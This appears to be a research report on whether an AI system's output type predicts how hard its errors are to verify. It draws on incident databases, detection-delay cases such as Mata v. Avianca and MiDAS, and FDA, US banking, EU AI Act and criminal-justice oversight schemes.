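Planting errors to test reviewers is easier for some outputs than others. A hospital could double a tumour's volume or add a false allergy to a discharge summary, as long as it corrected the error before anyone acted on it. A wrong risk score is harder to plant, because a 20% risk isn't wrong just because the patient recovers. The hospital could still feed the program false inputs and see whether nurses object to the result. To plant a bad treatment recommendation, it would need a case where experts agree that the treatment is clearly wrong, and those may be the cases where doctors need the least help.

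## Do incident records show which output types fail?

Incident databases collect reports of harm from AI systems in everyday use. They can't reliably show which output types fail most often, because a failure enters a database only if someone notices it and writes about it. A system with few entries may be reliable, or its errors may be so hard to spot that people rarely report them.

### How cases get into the databases

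Two of the best-known incident databases rely mainly on news articles. The AI Incident Database depends on volunteers, most of whom send in articles they happened to read. Human editors then decide whether each article describes an incident, which can be actual harm or a near miss, and group articles about the same event under one number.

The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor is mostly automatic. A news service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day supplies it with groups of articles about the same event. According to the OECD, language models then sort these events into incidents (an AI system contributed to harm), hazards (an AI system plausibly could contribute to harm), and unrelated news. Another model uses up to three of the articles to write the summary and choose the labels.

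Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) report in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that in spring 2026 the AI Incident Database held 1,460 incidents and the OECD monitor held 14,530 entries, made up of 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. Both have grown since. The OECD monitor's public listing, *AIM* (2025), showed about 17,048 entries in mid-September 2026. Atherton (2026), the AI Incident Database's editor, reports in *AI Incident Roundup* that the database added 148 incidents between May and July, which brought its numbering to 1618.

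Much of the difference in size comes from how the two databases count. The OECD monitor adds articles to an event for only four days, so a later article about the same event can become a new entry. Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for US cases from 2025 in which a chatbot had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 77 matching entries, but only three individual cases after removing duplicates and general articles about the problem.

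Human editing also distorts incident records. Atherton noticed reports of AI-generated videos around an election in Kosovo and then searched for older cases in the local press. As a result, at least 15 of the 148 new incidents concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. He warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs.

### The labels closest to output type

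Neither database sorts its entries into measurements, predictions, recommendations and generated content. The nearest label in the OECD monitor is "AI system task", which follows the OECD's framework for classifying AI systems. Of the 16 newest entries in mid-September 2026, 13 had a task label, and eight of those listed more than one task. Six of the 13 were labelled content generation, four recognition and two forecasting.

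The task label often doesn't identify an output that was wrong. One of the two forecasting entries is about a central banker's general warning about AI in finance, and no system made a bad forecast. An entry about two fatal Tesla crashes is labelled both recognition and reasoning, so the label doesn't show whether the cars failed to recognise what was on the road or chose the wrong manoeuvre.

The AI Incident Database has a more detailed set of labels, which Pittaras and McGregor (2022) introduced in *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*. The labels cover a system's goal, such as translation, the methods its developers used, and the technical causes of the failure. Annotators mark each label as "known" or "potential" and attach the passage that supports it. They can nearly always find the goal in news reports, but they often have to infer the cause. In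 the first 41 incidents, slightly more than half of all labels were "potential".

In 2024, only 188 of the more than 750 incidents in the database had these labels, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024). As of 2026, the database's *GMF* page gives totals for the five most common known goals. The last column of the table matches these goals to output types.

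| Goal of the system | Incidents | Closest output type |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous driving | 37 | None, because a car measures, predicts and acts |
| Face recognition | 24 | Measurement |
| Chatbot | 18 | Generated content |
| Content recommendation | 16 | Recommendation |
| Automated content curation | 15 | Measurement or recommendation, depending on whether it flags or ranks posts |

Annotators started with the first tenth of the database, which dates from before chatbots became popular, so this doesn't show that face recognition is more of a problem than chatbots.

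### Generated media and misuse

Before 2023, autonomous vehicles, face recognition and content moderation were among the systems that appeared most often in the AI Incident Database. Booth (2026) reports in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* that deepfake videos, which use AI to imitate real people, have since been linked to more incidents than all three combined. The MIT AI Risk Repository, which uses a language model to label the whole database, also finds that generating deepfake video is the most common purpose of the systems involved.

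Most of these incidents are not the kind of failure that verification is meant to catch. Suppose a fraudster asks for a video in which a company's finance director orders a bank transfer, and gets a convincing one. The video would pass the fraudster's check because it is good enough for its intended use. The employee who receives it must instead find out whether it is genuine.

Misuse makes up a large and growing share of the records. An earlier version of the labels in the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* attributed 35% of all incidents, and 57% of incidents from 2025, to malicious actors. About three-quarters of the malicious cases were fraud, scams or targeted manipulation.

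Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed breakdown for generative AI in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*. They coded by hand what had gone wrong in 499 incidents from the AI Incident Database and a similar collection, allowing for several causes per incident.

| What went wrong | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Someone used the system maliciously | 198 |
| Someone used AI where people expected human work | 80 |
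| The system stated something false as fact | 56 |
| The output didn't fit the context, for example because it was gibberish | 36 |
| Someone used the system for professional work without properly checking the output | 23 |
| The system failed at common-sense reasoning | 2 |

False statements, unsuitable outputs and failures of common sense come closest to what this report means by a wrong output. Together they account for at most 94 of the 499 incidents, fewer than one in five. Among incidents involving generated content, false statements were a common cause for text, while malicious use was the most common cause for images, video and audio.

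Li and colleagues contrast their results with an earlier analysis of 639 incidents involving all kinds of AI, in which most of the harm was not malicious. Removing misuse would therefore probably reduce the count for generated content more than the counts for other output types. The rise of deepfakes is weak evidence that generated content is hard to verify, because most of the systems involved did what their users wanted.

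### Why the remaining counts can't rank output types

Even without misuse, the number of incidents in a database depends on four things:

recorded incidents = uses × failure rate × share noticed × share reported

Suppose people use two systems a million times each, and the press reports 0.1% of the failures people notice. System A fails 1% of the time, and people notice half of its failures. System B fails 5% of the time, but people notice only 1% of its failures.

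| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Uses | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Failures | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| Failures that someone notices | 5,000 | 500 |
| Expected records | 5 | 0.5 |

System B looks ten times safer in the database even though it fails five times as often. The share of failures that people notice depends largely on how hard the outputs are to check, so the systems that are hardest to verify tend to have the fewest records per failure. The database can't correct for this because it doesn't include failures that nobody noticed.

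Mengesha and colleagues break noticing and reporting into six steps. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise that AI was involved and record it. The record then has to reach someone who reports it, and the database has to pick up the report and accept it as an incident. If half of the cases that reached each step got through it, fewer than 2% of all cases would end up in the database.

Incident records are much more likely to include some harms than others. A chatbot's shocking reply can spread across social media within hours. Mengesha and colleagues contrast this with a credit-scoring model that penalises people from certain postcodes in a country where few journalists write in English. A rejected applicant sees only their own result, and nobody finds out whether they would have repaid.

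Changes in how much people use a system can also make incident counts misleading. In the AI Incident Database, Mengesha and colleagues found two entries from 2024 and 12 from 2025 that matched their question about chatbots and self-harm. They estimate that US users had about 4 million conversations with chatbots about suicide or self-harm in 2024 and 12 million in 2025, and that the chatbots responded badly in about 2.4 million (60%) of the 2024 conversations and 4 million (33%) of the 2025 ones. The number of entries rose sixfold even though the estimated share of bad responses fell.

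These estimates are rough because they apply OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT to all chatbots. When Mengesha and colleagues allowed for the uncertainty, they put the probability that use had risen while the rate of harm had fallen at only 59%. The example still shows that the number of entries is weak evidence of the failure rate, even for one kind of system and one kind of harm.

Media interest also changes over time. An OECD (2026) presentation reports that the number of incidents in its monitor is rising but has remained stable relative to all AI news. This pattern would result if journalists were simply writing more about AI, although more use of AI could also produce it.

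Companies involved in 1,901 incidents had reported fewer than 2% of them in their filings to the US financial regulator, according to *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026). A legal duty to report would make public a larger share of the failures that companies notice, but they can't report errors they haven't noticed.

### How long errors go unnoticed

Time to detection, the delay between a system's first wrong output and when someone notices the error, is more closely related to verification than incident counts are. It doesn't grow just because more people use a system or journalists find the subject interesting. A few well-documented cases show how widely it can vary.

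In *Mata v. Avianca*, a lawsuit against an airline, a lawyer filed a brief on 1 March 2023 that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented. On 15 March, the airline's lawyers told the court that they couldn't find several of them. Later that year, a lawyer for Michael Cohen, Donald Trump's former lawyer, filed a document citing three decisions that Google's chatbot Bard had made up. The judge questioned the citations about two weeks later.

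Errors in two government systems lasted much longer. In October 2013, the US state of Michigan introduced MiDAS, a program that checked unemployment claims for fraud and could accuse people without human review. Claimants sued in April 2015. The state later reviewed about 22,000 of the fully automated findings and announced in December 2016 that 93% were wrong.

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud and demanded large repayments. From 2013, it used a risk model to select applications for closer inspection. In 2017 the national ombudsman criticised the treatment of a group of parents, and in 2020 the data protection authority found that the model's use of nationality was discriminatory.

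| Case | Output type | Wrong outputs began | Discovery | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Mata v. Avianca* | Generated content | March 2023 | March 2023 | 2 weeks |
| Cohen filing | Generated content | November 2023 | December 2023 | About 2 weeks |
| MiDAS | Measurement | October 2013 | 2015 (lawsuit) or 2016 (review) | 1.5 to 3 years |
| Dutch risk model | Measurement | About 2013 | 2017 (ombudsman) or 2020 (regulator) | About 4 to 7 years |

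Both government systems count as measuring systems here because they assessed an existing fact, either whether a claim was fraudulent or whether an application was incorrect. The errors in generated text became known within weeks, while the measurement errors took years to become known, which is the opposite of what the common claim implies.

The length of the delay depends on what counts as discovery. Many people whom MiDAS accused knew they had done nothing wrong as soon as they heard of the accusation, although the state had sent some of its questions to online accounts they no longer used. The person affected could therefore sometimes check an output quickly, but it took years to check the system and establish that nearly all of its automated accusations were false. It can also be unclear when a delay began. Paeth and colleagues note that nobody knows exactly when the faulty algorithmic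 parts entered the Dutch process.

The cases also differ in ways that have little to do with output type. A lawyer has a strong motive to look up the other side's citations, and legal databases make it easy to check whether a decision exists. People who depend on benefits have less money and influence, and they can't inspect the other cases a system has decided. Where nobody has a strong motive to check, invented references can go unnoticed for longer, as they did in the computer science papers that got through peer review.

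These four cases show that errors in measurements don't always come to light sooner than errors in generated text, but they can't establish how long either kind usually lasts. MiDAS and the Dutch scandal are famous partly because they went on for so long, and the court cases are easy to find because judges publish their decisions.

A larger collection of cases would still leave out the errors that nobody has found. Suppose two systems each make 100 errors. People find 90 of the first system's errors and five of the second's, each after two weeks, and never find the rest. The average time to detection is two weeks for both systems. A better measure is the share of all errors that people find by a given time:

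share found by time t = errors found within t / all errors

After two weeks, this is 90% for the first system and 5% for the second. Estimating the total number of errors requires thoroughly rechecking a random sample of outputs, including those that nobody has questioned. For example, a researcher could look up every citation in the briefs filed in one court in a given month and count how many of the invented ones the court had already caught. A researcher could also plant errors and count how many are caught.

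Incident databases could help by recording when someone discovered each error. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv0*, an older set of labels, has fields for when an incident began and ended, but not for when it was discovered. The date an entry was added is no substitute. In mid-2026, the database added the case of Kimberlee Williams, whom police in Maryland allegedly arrested by mistake in June 2021 after a face recognition match. The case took five years to reach the database, but that doesn't show how long the police took to realise they had the wrong person.

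## Do regulators set oversight by output type?

Regulators use output type mainly to decide which rules cover a system, and they seldom follow the order in the common claim. US law exempts some software that makes medical recommendations from device rules, but not software that measures a tumour on a scan. The EU sorts AI systems mostly by what people use them for. Within each set of rules, the amount of oversight depends largely on how much harm an error could do.

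### Medical recommendations that US law exempts

Software for diagnosing or treating disease normally counts as a medical device in the US, which puts it under the FDA's rules. In 2016 Congress took some decision-support software out of that definition, as the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains. To qualify, a software function has to meet four criteria:

1. It doesn't acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal such as a heart trace.
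2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software.

The hospital's tumour program reads a scan, so it fails the first criterion and remains a device. The treatment program can be exempt if it works from the patient's record and shows the doctor which findings and guidelines led to its proposal. The tumour program can therefore face stricter oversight than the treatment program, which is the reverse of the claimed ordering.

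The fourth criterion covers only part of checking. A doctor who reads the guideline can confirm that the proposed treatment follows from it, but this doesn't show whether the patient would do better on another treatment, which is what makes recommendations hard to verify. The criterion also depends on what the software is intended to make possible, not on whether busy doctors review the basis for a recommendation. Studies of human reviewers suggest that doctors who do review it often won't catch errors.

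The first criterion is about inputs, so the FDA can regulate two programs differently even if they produce the same output. A program that reads a scan and recommends surgery is a device, while one that makes the same recommendation from a radiologist's written findings may be exempt.

The FDA's 2022 guidance interpreted the exemption narrowly. Software that gave a single specific recommendation, or a risk score for a specific disease, did not qualify. The January 2026 version is more permissive. The FDA now accepts that sometimes only one option makes clinical sense, and it does not intend to enforce device rules against software that recommends that option and meets the other criteria. It also no longer excludes all risk scores for specific diseases. Oversight can therefore differ between two systems that both make predictions. An estimate of a patient's long-term cardiovascular risk can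 avoid active regulation, while a sepsis alarm remains regulated because a doctor who has to act at once has no time to review its basis.

The exemption also covers only software for health professionals. If a company offered identical treatment advice directly to patients, the FDA's usual policies would apply. And the law allows the FDA to bring an exempt function back under its rules if the function is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

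### A proposed grid for generative devices

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper about medical devices that use generative AI. It starts from a concern the FDA had already raised in 2024, which is close to the common claim. The concern is that generative devices may have too wide a range of inputs and outputs for the usual testing on a representative sample (quoted in Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*).

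The FDA proposes a grid with two axes rather than the same close oversight for every generative device. The first axis is what a function does. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) lists four levels for this axis: giving non-directive information, directing someone to act, acting under a professional's supervision, and acting alone. The second axis is the consequence of relying on a wrong output, from limited to severe.

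The FDA's examples show how both axes matter. The table arranges those that Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) reports.

| What the function does | Lower consequence | Higher consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Directs someone to act | Suggests hydrocortisone for a poison ivy rash | Advises on adjusting a long-acting insulin dose |
| Acts alone | Prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat | Starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke |

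The lowest level of activity includes predictions. According to MedTech Dive, the FDA's example is a score for the risk of a future cardiovascular event. The next level consists largely of recommendations, such as telling a patient to seek emergency care. So if the consequences are equal, the FDA would rank a recommendation above a prediction, which matches the common claim. But it would do so because the recommendation pushes someone towards an action, not because it is harder to check.

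Lenz compares the grid with ISO 14971, an international standard for medical device risk management, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. Fewer people can stop a wrong output when a function acts more independently, so the activity axis mainly affects the chance that a check misses an error in the earlier formula for expected harm. The other axis represents the harm from a missed error. Neither axis includes the error rate, which has to be established by testing.

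A person who is in a position to stop an error may not be able to recognise it. The FDA is considering whether functions for patients pose greater risks than those for professionals, because patients may be less able to judge an output. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's advisory, the FDA raises a similar question about generalists and specialists. The FDA itself links the issue to the decision-support exemption, which also depends on whether the user can evaluate the output independently.

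### Testing a device like a doctor

The FDA is considering "competency-based" testing for devices that take open-ended inputs, modelled loosely on how medicine trains and licenses doctors. No exam covers every patient a doctor will meet, so examiners test a range of abilities and infer how the doctor will handle other cases. The FDA would test the finished device this way, as patients or professionals will use it, rather than the underlying language model alone.

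The first stage is benchmarking, which uses reusable tests away from patients. Innolitics lists ten elements of benchmarking. Some concern safety, such as whether the device recognises an emergency, stays within its intended role and indicates when it is uncertain. Others cover medical knowledge, dose calculations and clear communication. Testers would also repeat and reword questions, compare results across patient groups, and examine how a device plans and carries out a series of actions.

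One generative device can face separate tests of its numbers, advice and explanations. It might calculate doses correctly but reassure a patient who needs an ambulance, and a single score for "generated content" would not show that the doses were right and the advice was wrong.

The second stage, clinical confirmation, could take any of five forms, roughly in order of rigour:

- running the device on past patients' data
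- "shadow deployment", in which the device runs in a working clinic but staff don't see its outputs
- conversations with actors who play patients
- review of real cases by clinicians
- a prospective study, which may be a randomised trial.

The amount of testing would depend on the device's risk, and the FDA doesn't expect every device to need a prospective study. That leaves a gap in testing for devices that recommend treatments, because shadow deployment can't show how patients would have fared on those treatments.

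For outputs with no single correct answer, the FDA suggests comparing the device with the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians, or with a median clinician in practice. A language model could also judge the outputs, but the FDA would expect it to be independent of both the device's maker and the developer of the device's underlying model.

If a device's abilities are more uneven than a doctor's, an exam is weaker evidence of how it will perform. A doctor who calculates ten insulin doses correctly will probably get the eleventh right, but a language model may fail when someone rewords the question. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, objects to the idea of generalised "competency" for a similar reason in its *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). It wants the FDA to test devices on the specific tasks they are meant for, without implying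 that they have human-like competence.

Lenz thinks the two stages are essentially new names for verification and validation, which device makers already carry out. She also points out that makers need pass marks before they test, but the FDA doesn't discuss how they should set requirements for a device that may keep changing and whose outputs vary.

The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale if the device is monitored more closely afterwards. Monitoring could include repeating the benchmarks, having clinicians review a sample of real outputs, and watching for declining performance. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies prepare FDA submissions, strongly favours this trade because it would reduce the cost of reaching the market. Lenz notes that the FDA's device center has suggested such trades before but has been reluctant to make them.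 Monitoring protects patients only if it finds errors quickly, and hospitals used Epic's sepsis program for years before an independent evaluation showed how many cases it missed.

The FDA describes the *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* as a basis for discussion, not draft or final guidance, and the paper proposes no policy changes. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA doesn't specify how much evidence each part of the grid would require, or how the grid relates to the three existing risk classes for devices. After the FDA published a similar discussion paper on AI in 2019, the main guidance documents took years to appear.

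The FDA's comment period closed on 19 October 2026. The agency received more than 500 comments, according to *GenAI*, a report from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. In early November, Reuter (2026) reported in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that the FDA still planned to develop its policy.

### Bank guidance that leaves generative AI out

In US banking, the main guidance on models covers systems based partly on their output type. The Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators issued *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2) on 17 April 2026, replacing guidance from 2011. It defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into "quantitative estimates". This definition includes a program that estimates the chance of a loan default but excludes simple spreadsheet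 arithmetic.

A footnote in the guidance excludes generative and agentic AI. The regulators explain that these technologies are "novel and rapidly evolving", and make no claim about how hard the outputs are to check. They say a bank's own risk management should determine the controls for any system the guidance doesn't cover. A bank could therefore supervise a customer chatbot more closely than its default model without contradicting the guidance.

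The guidance sets no enforceable standards, even for the models it covers. Regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they can act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. They expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

The guidance ties the rigour of oversight for the models it covers mainly to materiality, which combines a model's purpose with how much of the business depends on it. Suppose a bank uses the same default model for $20 million of boat loans and $20 billion of mortgages. Each prediction is equally hard to check, but the model's use for mortgages deserves more thorough testing because errors there could cost far more. The regulators also consider a model's inherent risk, which grows with its complexity, its assumptions and the limits of its data. Inherent risk is closer to verification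 difficulty, though a complex model can be easy to check if the outcomes it predicts are known quickly.

The focus on numbers has a practical advantage. The guidance includes outcomes analysis, which compares a model's outputs with what later happened. A bank can compare predicted defaults with actual ones, while no later outcome would show whether a chatbot's email was accurate. But the guidance also applies to a model whose predictions about rejected applicants nobody can check, so a numerical output doesn't guarantee an outcome to compare it with.

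The boundary also depends on both output and technology, since the definition of a model refers to its output and the footnote refers to its technology. Suppose a bank uses a large language model to read loan applications and estimate each applicant's probability of default. The output is a quantitative estimate, but the footnote appears to exclude the model because it is generative. An older statistical program that gave the same probabilities would be in scope, even though the bank would have to wait just as long to learn who defaulted.

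### Uses and exceptions in the EU

The EU's AI Act reserves many of its strictest duties, including human oversight under Article 14, for "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (19 May 2026) describe two ways a system can qualify. It can be a regulated product, or a safety component of one, that requires an independent assessment, as many medical devices do. Or it can have a use listed in Annex III of the Act, such as assessing job applicants or people's creditworthiness.

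The list includes some systems but not others that produce the same type of output. It includes software that identifies people remotely by their faces, but not software that only confirms that a traveller is the person in their passport, though both measure how similar two faces are. It also includes credit scoring but exempts AI that detects financial fraud.

Article 6(3) then exempts some systems with a listed use if they don't pose a significant risk of harm, for example because they don't materially influence a decision. A system can qualify if it does one of four things:

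- performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents into categories
- improves work that a person has already completed, such as the wording of a letter
- looks for patterns in past decisions, such as unusual marks from a teacher, without replacing or influencing the original assessment unless a person reviews it properly
- prepares for an assessment, for example by translating documents.

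The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, meaning one that automatically processes personal data to evaluate things such as their health, finances or performance at work. As a result, a system that generates text can be treated more lightly than one that makes predictions. In a recruitment office, a program that polishes a manager's written assessment could be exempt, but one that predicts how well each applicant will do the job could not.

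This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's skepticism about predicting people's futures better than it fits the common claim. But profiling differs from prediction because it also covers judgments about the present, such as whether an employee is productive, and excludes predictions about things other than people.

The EU AI Act has one rule that closely follows output type. Article 50 generally requires companies whose systems generate synthetic audio, images, video or text to mark the output so that software can detect that AI made it. People can use the mark to find out that AI made a picture of a flood, but not whether the flood happened.

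The Act originally applied its high-risk duties to the uses in Annex III from August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying those duties until as late as December 2027, and the duties for AI in regulated products until as late as August 2028.

### Asking directly whether a system can be validated

The *AI User Decision Framework* (2026) comes closest to addressing verification difficulty itself. A task force of the Council on Criminal Justice, a US think tank, wrote this voluntary framework for police, courts and prisons. Agencies using it answer five questions about a system's complexity. One is whether they are confident that they can "fully validate the system's performance before deployment", with the possible answers "yes, completely", "partially", and "no or with great difficulty". The others are whether staff can trace how the system reaches its outputs, whether the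 same input always gives the same output, whether the system uses only structured data, and whether its logic is fixed.

If a system is complex, the task force recommends independent technical validation, explanations for individual cases and continued checks after deployment. The answers also feed into a separate risk rating, because errors may be harder to detect in a system that is hard to validate. The task force therefore links difficulty to oversight, as the common claim does, but it does not infer difficulty from output type.

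Difficulty is only one part of the risk rating. Agencies also answer eight questions about consequences, including whether a system influences decisions such as arrest or sentencing and whether it monitors people. A single "yes" probably makes the risk "substantial", which brings further safeguards such as a legal analysis and a full reassessment every year. The task force deliberately set this bar low, suggesting that substantial risk might begin at 4 on a scale from 1 to 10.

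The question about validation is more useful than an output label, but agencies may answer it badly. The Public Safety Assessment helps judges decide whom to detain before trial by adding up points for facts such as a defendant's age and previous convictions. It is hard to validate because nobody can observe what detained defendants would have done if judges had released them. But an official might assume it is easy to validate because it is easy to trace, uses structured data and always gives the same answer.

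The task force's description of systems that are hard to validate mentions ambiguous inputs and subjective answers, but not missing outcomes, so the framework probably underestimates how hard the Public Safety Assessment is to validate. The framework would still require independent validation, because the assessment influences detention and that consequence makes it a substantial risk.

### How the five schemes compare

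| Scheme | What it does with output type | What else it weighs |
|---|---|---|
| US exemption for decision support | Exempts some recommendations but keeps software that analyses images or signals under device rules | Who uses the software, whether they can review its basis, and how urgent the decision is |
| FDA's proposed grid | Covers generative devices and ranks outputs that direct action above those that inform | Independence, the consequence of a wrong output, and possibly the user's expertise |
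| US bank guidance | Covers quantitative estimates and leaves out generative and agentic AI | Purpose, financial exposure, complexity and limits of the data |
| EU AI Act | Mostly ignores it, but requires marks on synthetic content | Intended use, influence on decisions, and profiling |
| Council on Criminal Justice framework | Doesn't sort by it, though ambiguous outputs count as harder to validate | Liberty, legal rights, the consequences of errors, and how far the agency can validate the system |

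### The case for using output type anyway

Output type has two advantages as a legal test, even if it is a rough guide to verification difficulty. A regulator can usually identify it from a product description before any testing, and a company can predict which rules will apply before it builds the product. Verification difficulty is harder to establish early. A lender can't know at that stage how well a program predicts defaults on three-year loans, and a vendor has a reason to describe its product as easy to validate.

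An output label also takes little work to apply. Suppose, with invented figures, that an official needs one hour to classify a product by output type and 40 hours to assess how hard it is to verify. Using the label saves 39 hours per product. If it puts 20 more products in every 100 under the wrong level of oversight, it is worth using only when

0.2 × cost of one misclassification < 39 hours

so each mistake must cost society less than the equivalent of 195 hours of an official's time. That may be true of film recommenders. It is very unlikely for medical devices, where one misclassified product could injure many patients.

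Disputes over borderline products reduce the saving. The Chamber of Commerce argues that the FDA's line between "non-directive" and "action-directing" information isn't clear, so companies may describe similar devices differently and reviewers may lack a common standard. The FDA acknowledges that the difference may be a matter of degree. A chatbot can begin with general information about chest pain and, five replies later, tell the patient to stay at home. Adding "talk to your doctor" doesn't change that instruction, and the FDA would not consider the advice less directive because of it.

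The EU faces a similar problem with preparatory tasks. A program that summarises job applications seems to do only preparatory work, but it can influence the recruiter's decision by leaving out an applicant's best qualification.

If one product in five leads to a dispute that takes 100 hours, the average time needed to classify by output type rises from one hour to 21. The time saved falls to 19 hours, so the label is worth using only if a mistake wastes less than 95 hours. Assessing verification difficulty directly would also cause disputes, but they would at least be about whether someone can check the system.

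The Chamber also warns that sharp boundaries encourage companies to design products around the categories rather than the risk. It has an interest in lighter regulation, but the concern applies to any test that depends on a label, since a company can sometimes reword an output without changing the result. The Chamber would prefer requirements to rise gradually with risk. Companies would then gain less by moving a product into another category, but officials would have to examine each product more closely, and companies would find it harder to predict what they must do.

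## What predicts verification difficulty better, and how can oversight be set by it?

The question a system answers is probably a better guide to verification difficulty than the form of its answer. Difficulty depends on whether anyone can find out the right answer, how soon, and whether people agree on what counts as right. One way to test this is to keep a judgment fixed and change only how the system expresses it.

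### One judgment in three forms

Suppose an emergency department uses software to judge whether to admit a patient with pneumonia. The software could report a 20% risk that the patient will deteriorate at home, recommend admission, or write a paragraph that mentions low oxygen and kidney disease and concludes that admission is safer.

Admission is worthwhile if

risk × harm that admission would prevent > cost of admission

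Suppose admission prevents 10 units of harm in a patient who would otherwise deteriorate, but causes 1 unit of harm to every patient admitted. Admission is then worthwhile when the risk of deterioration is above 10%, so "admit" is the right advice for a patient whose risk is 20%. If admission prevents only 4 units, the threshold rises to 25%, and the same advice is wrong even though the risk score is correct. Checking the advice therefore requires evidence about the benefits of admission as well as the risk.

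In another way, the advice is easier to check. If the patient's true risk is 15%, the score is wrong but "admit" is still right, because the score and the true risk are both above 10%. Someone needs evidence about the benefits of admission either way, since a doctor who sees only the score also has to weigh them.

The paragraph adds facts that the doctor can compare with the record in a minute or two. Checking them is extra work, but it doesn't settle whether the patient would have deteriorated at home. All three forms depend on that, and nobody will find out once the doctor admits the patient.

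The form of an output does affect how people respond to it. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022), 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts read summaries of calls about men in a mental health crisis and chose whether to send medical help or the police. Some saw advice from a language model that the researchers had biased to suggest the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. The advice appeared either as a recommendation to call the police or as a flag for risk of violence.

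A biased recommendation to call the police nearly tripled the odds that clinicians would call them (odds ratio 2.82), while a biased flag had no detectable effect (0.87). But the flag was no easier to verify, since it came from the same model and the same call. Non-experts also paid little attention to flags from an unbiased model, so they seem to have discounted flags in general rather than spotted the errors. Clinicians followed unbiased flags to some extent, so they may have been able to tell good flags from bad ones. Adam and colleagues suggest instead that clinicians found the biased model unreasonable because it called for the police so often.

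Evidence on phrasing is thin. The review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* found only two studies of communication style. Outside medicine, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports that people recovered from 37.5% of an AI's wrong predictions when they saw its probability, and from 16.2% when they saw a written explanation. But they accepted more of the correct predictions with the explanation, and overall accuracy did not differ significantly.

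The form of the output can also change how often the system is right. In *Scored vs. Generated Readouts in Behavioral Language Models* (2026), models ranked cases better by 3 to 14 points of AUC (on a 100-point scale) when they gave a score directly than when they wrote text first. Writing the explanation after the score did not measurably worsen the ranking. A hospital that wants both a score and an explanation could therefore ask for the score first.

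### Existing accounts of what makes checking easy

The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier’s Law*, argues that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He lists five conditions:

- everyone agrees what a good solution is
- checking a solution takes seconds
- a checker can handle many solutions at once
- the result of the check closely tracks the solution's quality
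- the check can rank solutions, not just pass or fail them.

None of these refers to output type, and in Wei's examples, outputs of the same type differ in how hard they are to verify. Essays and code are both generated content, but fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it, while good tests can check code quickly. A proposed diet takes a moment to state but years to evaluate. Preparation can also make the same output easier to verify. Reading code to find out whether it works is tedious, but once someone writes tests, they can check that same code without reading it.

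As evidence, Wei points out that most AI benchmarks have been easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them. But he also says benchmarks that fail the first four conditions struggle to become popular, so his evidence includes few tasks that are hard to verify.

Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* gives a more direct comparison, based on one researcher's estimates from early 2026. It compares the length of tasks, measured by how long they take humans, that AI systems complete with a 50% success rate. That length was about 20 times greater for software tasks that are easy and cheap to verify and need few new ideas than for METR's standard set of tasks. Output type is unlikely to explain the gap, since both sets consist mostly of programming and similar technical work. Verifiability isn't the whole explanation either, because the easily verified tasks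 also let an AI system improve its work gradually, by writing tests and making corrections until the work passes.

If AI makes more errors where checking is hard, averages will understate the risk. For example, half of a company's outputs might be easy to check, with errors in 1% of them and a check that misses 10% of those errors. The other half might be hard to check, with errors in 10% of them and a check that misses 50% of those errors. Multiplying the average error rate (5.5%) by the average miss rate (30%) gives an estimate that 1.65% of outputs contain a missed error, but the true figure is 2.55%.

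Economists have tried to put a price on checking. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, propose that

cost to verify = w × t / S

where w is an expert's wage, t is the delay before the truth about an outcome appears, and S is the expert's experience. The delay is milliseconds for an error that stops a program from compiling, and years for a start-up investment. It matters even if the expert spends little time on the check, because they remain responsible for any undetected error in the meantime. Experience helps an expert to anticipate the outcome, but it can also raise the price. An expert with twice the experience and three times the wage costs half as much again.

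A check is affordable if someone would pay more than it costs. Catalini and colleagues expect firms to use AI without adequate checks where automation is cheap but verification is unaffordable. They also think chatbots, image generators and short pieces of code spread first because people could verify the outputs in seconds, which is nearly the opposite of the common claim.

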